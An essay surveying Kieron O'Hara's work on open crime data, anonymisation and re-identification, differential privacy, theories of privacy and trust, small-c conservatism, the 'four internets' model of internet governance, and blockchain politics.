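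The government responded by making the locations deliberately vague. O'Hara suggested exploring a system in which victims could agree to the publication of more exact locations, but did not recommend it because of the paperwork. He also warned that if victims stay away from the police because "their" crime will appear on a map, the map becomes less accurate and the police have a harder job. The UK government's *Police.uk* later described a compromise in which the site had begun to tie some crimes to stations, shopping centres and nightclubs, and might in future give exact locations where privacy was not an issue. By September 2013, according to the Public Sector Transparency Board (2013), the site had received 56 million visitors.

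Minutes of the Crime and Justice Transparency Sector Panel (2014) illustrate the work. Twenty-five people attended the meeting on 14 February, including civil servants, police representatives, a barrister, a journalist, open-data specialists and an official from the Information Commissioner's Office. The Home Office planned to replace the label "undetected" on unsolved crimes with a fuller description of what had happened. For publication, however, it would reduce each description to one of three broad responses, because the full version could cause harm. For example, if the entry for an assault on a small estate read "victim unwilling to give evidence", it might help the attacker and reveal private information to the neighbours.

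The panel also discussed stolen vehicles. Some organisations opposed publishing registration numbers together with the identification numbers stamped on the vehicles, since criminals could use the pairs. The barrister, Francis Davey, asked whether the Home Office could release two separate lists. That would help only if readers could not match the lists using other details, such as the model and the date of the theft.

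Much of the meeting was about releasing data rather than withholding them. John Moss had won a competition with Check That Bike, which lets buyers compare a bicycle's serial number with lists of stolen ones, but he had struggled to get the numbers from police forces. The Metropolitan Police wanted a definite policing purpose and the staff to do the work. O'Hara agreed to write to the Home Secretary in support. The Crime and Justice Transparency Sector Panel could ask for data and comment on proposals, but it had to persuade the police and the courts, so it had less power than O'Hara's report had imagined for such bodies. His scheme also relied on businesses to ask for data, and few may have done so. In February 2013 he chaired a seminar on "the Mysterious Case of the Disappearing Apps", which he wrote up in *Open Data Comes to Market* (O'Hara, 2013).

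### Anonymisation and its setting

O'Hara was also one of the leads of the UK Anonymisation Network (UKAN), a group of professionals that, according to The Conversation, was funded by the Information Commissioner's Office. Its main product was *The Anonymisation Decision-Making Framework* (2016), a practical guide that O'Hara wrote with Mark Elliot, Elaine Mackey and Caroline Tudor. Elliot, Mackey and O'Hara brought out a second edition in 2020, after the GDPR came into force.

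The problem they addressed is that removing names does not make people anonymous. Suppose a clinic deletes the names from four invented records and puts the rest online:

| Year of birth | Sex | Postcode district | Reason for visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Female | SO17 | Diabetes |
| 1971 | Male | SO17 | Depression |
| 1971 | Male | SO17 | Depression |
| 1986 | Female | SO17 | Alcohol dependence |

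A neighbour knows that Ann, born in 1986, goes to this clinic. Only one record fits her, so he learns why she goes. He also knows that Tom, born in 1971, is a patient. Two records fit Tom, and the neighbour cannot tell which is his, but both give the same reason. Computer scientists call a table *k*-anonymous if every person in it looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others. Tom's part of the table meets that standard for *k* = 2, but it still reveals why he goes to the clinic.

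In his 2011 report, O'Hara cites a study by the American computer scientist Latanya Sweeney of the 54,805 people on the voters' list of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Date of birth alone was unique for 12 per cent of them, date of birth and sex for 29 per cent, and date of birth and full postal code for 97 per cent.

The clinic could delete the years of birth, but the table would then be useless for studying how drinking varies with age. The Framework therefore asked organisations to judge data together with their environment, meaning the other data available, the people with access, the rules those people work under, and the security of the buildings and computers. On this view, the same four records can be anonymous in a locked room but not on the Web. The clinic could keep the table in such a room, admit only researchers who have signed an agreement, and check whatever they take out. Ann's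 neighbour would never see the table, and a researcher who had never heard of Ann would have nothing to match it with.

This was a change of emphasis for O'Hara. In 2011 he had preferred "disguise" to "anonymise", because "anonymise" wrongly implies that the attempt has succeeded. He had also rejected routine controls on access, since open data are meant for everybody. The Framework kept the word "anonymise" but used it to mean managing risk, partly by controlling access. That approach suits hospital records better than police.uk, where anyone in the world can see the data.

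### The objection from computer science

The main technical objection is that nobody can list in advance what an outsider knows. In 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD rental company, published the film ratings of 500,000 customers, with names removed and some values altered. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight ratings were enough to single out 99 per cent of the records, even if two were wrong and the dates were out by up to two weeks. Someone might learn that much by chatting with a colleague about films. Almost any fact can identify a person in combination with others, though Netflix had assumed that film ratings do not. The legal scholar Paul Ohm concluded that European data protection law, which covers anyone who "can be identified", would cover practically everything.

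O'Hara answered in 2011 with an argument from Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Khaled El Emam. People still fit burglar alarms even though some burglars can defeat them. The famous re-identifications were the work of highly skilled researchers, and if the law treated anonymised data as personal data, nobody would have an incentive to anonymise. But O'Hara also saw that the comparison fails in one respect, because a burglar has to get in before the police arrive, whereas a published dataset is available for ever. In 2006 AOL withdrew a file of its users' searches within three days of releasing it, but copies were still circulating five years later. An attacker can wait for faster computers and for other people to publish the missing information.

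The Framework argued that useful data always carry some risk, so organisations should aim to make that risk negligible, publish openly only the data suited to it, and plan for something going wrong. This is sensible advice, but the people who must judge what counts as negligible cannot know what will be online in ten years.

Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork helped to develop, replaces part of that judgement with a proof. Its starting point is that some disclosures have nothing to do with being in the data. If a firm publishes its average salary, and someone knows that Mary earns half as much again, he can calculate her salary even if she works elsewhere. So the method promises only that adding or removing one person's record will hardly change what comes out. Formally, a randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and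 *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set of outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

With ε = 0.1, Ann's presence can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 per cent, whatever her neighbour knows. But the losses add up, so after ten such queries ε is 1 and her presence can multiply the probability by up to about 2.7.

O'Hara admired the theory of differential privacy but thought it impractical for open data. As far as anyone knew, he wrote, the owner had to keep the database and answer queries until the privacy "budget" ran out, and would then come under pressure to raise it. The US Census Bureau later used differential privacy to protect published tables from the 2020 census, so he was too pessimistic about publication. But he was right that somebody has to choose ε and that the choice is political.

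### *The Seven Veils of Privacy*

The 2011 report tried to mediate between lawyers, computer scientists and the public, who meant different things by a threat to privacy. O'Hara later extended this into a general account. His magazine article *The Seven Veils of Privacy* (2016) set out a framework of seven levels, and Manchester University Press published his book of the same name in July 2023. The book treats "privacy" as an ordinary word for a few simple, related ideas. People seem to disagree about it so much because some are arguing about rights, and others about conventions, preferences or the processing of data.

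The levels can be applied to a woman whose burglary appears on a crime map:

1. What privacy is: does the map affect her privacy, or that of her whole household as a group?
2. What has happened: has anyone actually worked out that the house is hers?
3. How it seems to her: she may feel exposed although nobody has looked, or may not know that the map exists.
4. What she wants: she might be glad for the neighbours to know, so that they lock their doors.
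5. What convention allows: in some streets people discuss burglaries freely, and in others asking would be rude.
6. What the law requires: is the dot on the map personal data?
7. What is right: does the public's interest in policing justify any loss of privacy?

Suppose an official says the map doesn't invade her privacy, because it complies with the law. She says it does, because she feels watched. A computer scientist finds that nobody could trace the dot to her house, and so agrees with the official. All three may be correct, since they are answering different questions.

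Several of the topics O'Hara discusses in the book involve mistaking an answer at one level for a definition of privacy. He denies, for example, that consent defines it. If the woman ticks a box allowing the police to publish her address, she has no complaint against them, but strangers still know more about her than before, so she has willingly given up some privacy.

Charles Raab, a political scientist whom O'Hara had consulted for the 2011 review, endorsed the book as "refreshingly provocative" and thought its levels help make sense of a supposedly chaotic subject. The levels sort out many confused arguments, but they cannot settle a dispute at the seventh level between people who agree about everything else.

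The first level is also disputed. Helen Nissenbaum, whose work O'Hara used in 2011, holds that information flows violate privacy when they break the norms of their social context. On her view, convention is part of what privacy is, so the first and fifth levels cannot be separated. One of O'Hara's examples from 2011 seems to support her. His wife would happily tell him what she was doing tomorrow, but would be annoyed if he found out by reading her diary, and relations would turn "glacial" if he sent her assistant a freedom of information request. He learns the same thing each time, so if only the diary and the request invade her privacy, the norms make the difference. To keep his levels apart, O'Hara has to hold that his wife gives up the same information in all three cases and, in the last two, objects to how he got it.

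## Trust, conservatism and the politics of the internet

O'Hara had been writing about trust for several years before he told the Cabinet Office that open data depended on it. His popular book *Trust: From Socrates to Spin* was out by January 2004, as Britain waited for Lord Hutton's report on the death of David Kelly, a weapons expert caught up in a dispute between the government and the BBC. O'Hara thought trust was far more common than people assumed, though many commentators took its collapse for granted. Tonkin (2004), in *A Week in Books*, quotes his conclusion that people trust "pretty well automatically" and do not lightly stop. Tonkin enjoyed the scepticism but thought the book covered far too many subjects, from Greek philosophy to the MMR vaccine.

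O'Hara also wrote for Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention, a government project on how the risks of using computers and networks might change over fifteen years. The Home Office led the project, and its findings came out in June 2004, according to *Cyber trust and crime prevention* (2006), a review of its first-year results. The project drew on about 260 experts, and O'Hara's known contribution is just an eight-page chapter, *The Ethics of Cyber Trust* (2005), in the resulting book. The project commissioned the book's fifteen papers, according to Mansell and Collins's *Introduction* (2005).

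### Trust and trustworthiness

O'Hara (2012) gave a more exact account in *Trust from the Enlightenment to the Digital Enlightenment*, where a trustworthy person is one who does what she claims she will do, all things being equal. The claim may come from someone else with the authority to make it, such as an employer or a software designer, and it covers only certain situations. A garage that promises to repair Fords on weekdays is not untrustworthy if it turns away a Ferrari on a Sunday. In O'Hara's example, saying that Barack Obama is not a trustworthy brain surgeon is no criticism of him, because he has never claimed to be one.

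Trust is the belief that someone is trustworthy. O'Hara writes it as a relation with six parts, Tr⟨*X*, *Y*, *Z*, *I*(*R*,*c*), *Deg*, *Warr*⟩. *X* trusts *Y* because of a claim *R* that *Z* has made about her. *I*(*R*,*c*) is what *X* takes the claim to mean in the situations *c* that matter to him, *Deg* is how confident he is, and *Warr* is his reason, such as *Y*'s reputation or *X*'s power to punish her. The important part is *I*, because *X* may misread the claim.

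A social networking site might state deep in its privacy policy that it may show users' photographs to advertisers, and then do so. The site has kept its word, but a user who thought "privacy policy" meant his photographs were private will feel betrayed. O'Hara pointed out that the US Federal Trade Commission checks whether a company follows its policy, not whether the policy protects anyone's privacy. The opposite happens when a fraudulent email looks as if it came from a bank and the customer trusts a sender who does not deserve it.

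As in the Framework for Web Science, the aim is for trust to follow trustworthiness, and O'Hara criticised the political scientist Francis Fukuyama for recommending a high-trust society without that condition. The aim is hard to achieve because *X* controls only his trust and *Y* only her trustworthiness. O'Hara illustrated the difficulty with an investment of €3:

| | *Y* is trustworthy | *Y* is untrustworthy |
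|---|---|---|
| *X* trusts her | *X* gains €10, *Y* gains €9 | *X* loses €3, *Y* gains €3 |
| *X* does not trust her | *X* gains nothing, *Y* loses €1 | Neither gains or loses |

O'Hara concluded that cautious people will miss the best outcome and that trust cannot be entirely rational. His own numbers don't quite support the second point. If *p* is the chance that *Y* is trustworthy, *X* can expect to gain from trusting her when 10*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, or when *p* is above 3/13 (about 23 per cent). *Y* does better by being trustworthy if she thinks the chance that *X* will trust her is above one in seven. Both can therefore act rationally with only modest confidence in each other. The problem is much worse if cheating pays *Y* €12, because she then does better to cheat whatever *X* does. They would then need something from outside the game, such as the credentials and penalties O'Hara suggests.

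O'Hara wrote in the 2004 book that we trust the man beside us on the bus not to pick our pocket. The reviewer Radford objected in *Trust* that this is only a reasonable assumption, which most of us make while keeping our wallet in an inside pocket. O'Hara's later definition makes the example harder to defend, because the man has claimed nothing. O'Hara allows claims to be implicit, so he could answer that anyone who boards a bus implicitly claims that they will behave. But if boarding a bus counts as a claim, so does the networking site's use of the word "privacy", and it is no longer clear that the site did what it claimed.

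### *After Blair* and David Cameron

In the 2012 paper O'Hara also drew on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who opposed the French Revolution. Burke thought planners cannot design usable institutions, because the strongest ones grow out of what people already do. O'Hara had been making a political case from the same tradition since *After Blair* (2005), published when the Conservative Party had lost two elections to Tony Blair and was about to lose a third. He wanted the party to rediscover what he called small-c conservatism, a philosophy of caution about social change that need not match the programme of any Conservative party. According to New Humanist, he traced it to the Greek sceptics Pyrrho and Sextus Empiricus, and judged that neither Michael Portillo nor Kenneth Clarke, two recent contenders for the leadership, accepted its fundamentals. The magazine's reviewer called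 the book masterly but thought it did not explain how the Conservatives could win.

David Cameron also reviewed it, before he became party leader that December. In *There Must Be No Right Turn for David Cameron*, a *Yorkshire Post* article, O'Hara (2006) recalled a favourable review in a national newspaper by an "unknown Tory policy wonk". The publisher advertised the revised edition, O'Hara's *After Blair* (2007), by quoting Cameron's praise for its "road map for a sustained Conservative recovery" and announcing that he was now following it. O'Hara was more modest, writing that it would be nice to think he had played a part, but that "cold hard logic" should have led Cameron to the same conclusion anyway.

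### The knowledge and change principles

In *Conservatism*, O'Hara (2011) reduced the philosophy to two principles. The knowledge principle is that our data and theories about society are highly uncertain, because society is complex and its institutions keep changing along with the people in them. The change principle is that any social change risks destroying something useful and may not achieve its aim, since people typically undervalue what they have and cannot foresee all the effects of an innovation. The burden of proof therefore falls on the innovator. Change should ideally come in small steps, reversible where possible and each rigorously evaluated before the next.

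Each principle depends on the other. The economist Friedrich Hayek also thought society too complex to plan, but he welcomed change and wrote an essay called "Why I Am Not a Conservative". Neither principle mentions God, the nation or the market, because O'Hara wanted premises that non-conservatives could accept. As a result, conservatives in different places will defend different things. An American conservative thinks a written constitution is essential, while a British one opposes it as an innovation. A left-winger can use the same argument to protect the welfare state.

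In the same essay, O'Hara praised the publication of government data. If a ministry proposed to put the results of all criminal trials online, searchable by name, the knowledge principle implies that nobody could say how employers, landlords and neighbours would use them. Under the change principle, the ministry would have to make the case, start with perhaps one court, and study the effects before adding a second. Publication would be hard to reverse because the ministry could close the website but could not recall the copies, as AOL found with its users' searches. The principles therefore seem to call for more caution than O'Hara's essay did, though his proposal to screen each dataset provides some of it. He also liked transparency for another conservative reason, that it would let small groups of citizens pursue their own needs instead of a planner's theory.

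### Does it protect injustice?

The burden of proof looks less reasonable to people whom the present arrangements treat badly. The philosopher Ted Honderich called conservatism "organised selfishness", and others have described it as a defence of inequality. O'Hara (2016), in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, replied that conservatives defend different things in different societies. In a fairly equal society, a conservative would resist new hierarchies, while in an unequal one she might want to spread power more widely to preserve stability. He added that change is less risky when things are already bad. Syria in 2016 had much less to lose than Luxembourg, so a conservative might welcome innovation there.

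This shows that the principles do not favour privilege as such. But Syria was bad for almost everyone, and the harder case is a country that is comfortable for most people and harsh to a few. The majority will see a lot to lose, so the few will have to prove that a reform is safe before they get it. O'Hara can say that a conservative who cares about fairness will count their suffering as a harm of leaving things alone. That is a good answer, but it depends on the conservative's concern for fairness, which comes from neither principle.

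Blackburn's *In The Shadows* (2021) made a general version of this point. The change principle protects "beneficial" institutions, but neither principle provides a way to identify them. O'Hara had treated an institution's survival as some evidence of its usefulness. Blackburn objected that if all theories about society are uncertain, there is no more reason to trust old knowledge than new. He also imagined a society that had always been poor, whose conservatives could regard poverty as unalterable.

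O'Hara (2021), in *What Conservatives Value*, accepted most of this but denied that it mattered. Conservatives inherit their values from their culture, he wrote, and use the two principles to persuade people who do not share those values. He imagined a Catholic campaigning in the Irish abortion referendum of 2018. She opposes abortion because she believes it is a sin, but she can warn other voters about the unknown effects of ending a long-standing ban. A Catholic in England cannot use that argument, because abortion has been legal there for fifty years and a ban would be the radical change.

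His other example was Margaret Thatcher's government. Some conservatives opposed its programme, some thought Britain's condition bad enough to justify it, and some tried to soften it. O'Hara considered all three responses authentically conservative, which means his principles are little help in judging the largest change in British policy for a generation. They are more useful for deciding how to carry out a policy than whether to adopt it.

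Reviewers of the 2011 book had made a similar complaint. Times Higher Education's reviewer found the philosophy unoriginal and closer to Karl Popper's "piecemeal social engineering" than to Hayek, and said that O'Hara's definition would make any sensible attitude to politics conservative. James Delingpole, a critic from the right, wrote in The Washington Times (2011) that O'Hara was telling Cameron what he wanted to hear, and summarized the book as the "art of the possible".

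O'Hara has held posts at two centre-right think tanks. He was a research fellow of the Centre for Policy Studies, which Thatcher helped to found, although his 2011 book treated her opponents in the Conservative Party as the real conservatives. Bright Blue, which promotes liberal conservatism, listed him as an associate fellow in a profile from about 2019.

### *Four Internets*

O'Hara combined his political interests with his work on the Web in *inequality.com* (2006), a book with David Stevens about fair access to the internet and the "digital divide" between those who have it and those who don't. He later worked with Wendy Hall on the question of who decides what users can see online and who may keep their data. *Four internets* (O'Hara and Hall, 2018), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada and Chatham House in London, described four views of how to govern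 the internet, each with powerful backers. They condensed it into a magazine article, *Four Internets* (O'Hara and Hall, 2019), and expanded it into a book, *Four Internets* (Hall and O'Hara, 2021).

On the Silicon Valley open internet, a false story on a social network about a hospital infecting its patients spreads like any other information, and people who know better are free to answer it. The internet's creators wanted open standards and no central authority, which suited both efficient engineering and free speech. But hate speech, viruses and stolen medical records spread just as freely.

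The European Union backs the Brussels bourgeois internet, which is fairly open but expects good behaviour. If a story about a hospital spread on a network, regulators and civil society would press the network to deal with it, and the hospital could not rebut it by publishing patients' records. The main instrument of this approach is the GDPR, and O'Hara and Hall noted that Brazil had passed a similar law. They thought the approach might reduce innovation.

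On the DC commercial internet, data and networks are private property, so the owner of the social network decides what happens to the story. The difference from Silicon Valley is clearest over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Supporters of the open internet want the government to enforce the rule to keep information flowing. On the DC view, enforcement would violate the provider's freedom of speech, and the provider and customer should settle the matter in their contract. In 2018 O'Hara and Hall associated this view with Washington's Republicans. A year later they named it after the city because the Supreme Court had followed it for decades under presidents of both parties.

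The Beijing paternal internet is a means of social control. Officials would remove the hospital story if they thought it disturbed public order, perhaps even if it were true. They could also trace whoever posted it. China's large technology firms have commercial freedom but work closely with the government. O'Hara and Hall thought all governments found this model somewhat attractive. Uganda, for example, taxed internet connections to discourage gossip, and subscriptions fell steeply.

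Russia acts as a spoiler to the other four internets. Its agents might have planted the hospital story to make people doubt the hospital, the newspapers and each other, even if nobody believed the story itself. O'Hara and Hall did not count this as a fifth internet because it is parasitic on other networks. They also warned against taking the labels too literally. Russia wants commerce and stability as well, and other countries, including the United States, hack and spread misinformation.

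In their view, the four internets remain connected because they share the technical protocols that move data. They compete for influence, especially over the half of the world's population that was not yet online. India's electronic identity system, Aadhaar, shows why the outcome matters. It gives a usable identity to people who had none, but it could also be used to control people. At least twenty governments were interested in copying it.

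ZDNET's *Four Internets, book review* quibbled with the labels. The American reviewer associated the big technology companies with San Francisco, not Washington, but accepted that O'Hara and Hall were describing policies and attitudes rather than where the technology was built. She also noted that they did not claim to solve the problems they raised. A list of ideals is difficult to test, since any government's departure from its label can be explained as a mixture of models. Like the seven levels of privacy, the list is useful for sorting out arguments.

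O'Hara and Hall expected the competition to shape artificial intelligence, because AI systems learn from data and each internet model has different rules for collecting it. In an article for Bright Blue, O'Hara contrasted Europe's regulated and fragmented data market with the advantages of the American technology giants and with China, where private firms follow the Party line. He and Hall thought China might be well placed because its people are enthusiastic users of online shopping and social media and its government is authoritarian. The argument treats data as the scarce resource and leaves out computing power and skilled researchers, so it can explain only part of any country's lead.

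### *Blockchain Politics*

O'Hara came back to trust in a later book, *Blockchain Politics*. Its publisher's page has no date, but the book must have appeared after December 2021, when he still gave *Four Internets* as his latest. He had meanwhile begun to write about populism. *Burkean conservatism, legibility and populism* (2021) traces many populist grievances to innovations that make a society less "legible", or harder for its own members to understand.

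A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no bank or official has to be in charge of it. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and carries out an agreement automatically. If Ann buys a bicycle from a stranger, the program can hold her money and release it when the courier reports delivery. Enthusiasts call this "trustless trust", because Ann can deal with the seller without trusting him. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, in *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, describe the technology as a source of confidence and deny that it is trustless. Ann still relies on the courier's report and on whoever wrote the program. In O'Hara's terms, she is trusting her own reading of what the code will do, though few buyers can read code.

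O'Hara uses the technology as a metaphor for politics. He thinks liberal democracies have become so individualistic that people see trust as a weakness to engineer away. He compares today's far-right populists and supporters of identity politics to the peasants and Puritans of the seventeenth century, and argues that both undermine representative democracy. Representative democracy depends on the losers of an election trusting the winners with power for a few years, and people who regard their opponents as wicked will not do that. He proposes a conservative remedy in which rival parties accept what is good in existing democracies and commit to sustaining it.

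The publisher prints praise from two academics, including Martin Beckstein, who had earlier argued that O'Hara's kind of conservatism was not enough to make someone a true conservative. Beckstein commends the book's account of how uncompromising progressives, like the populists they oppose, damage a politics of compromise. This praise doesn't show that the argument is right, and O'Hara's own theory of trust gives grounds for an objection. If the aim is for people to trust only the trustworthy, some of the distrust he regrets may be justified. De Filippi and colleagues describe blockchain as a response to the loss of trust after the 2008 financial crisis. A saver whose bank had misled her was right to stop trusting it, and it was the bank that needed to change.
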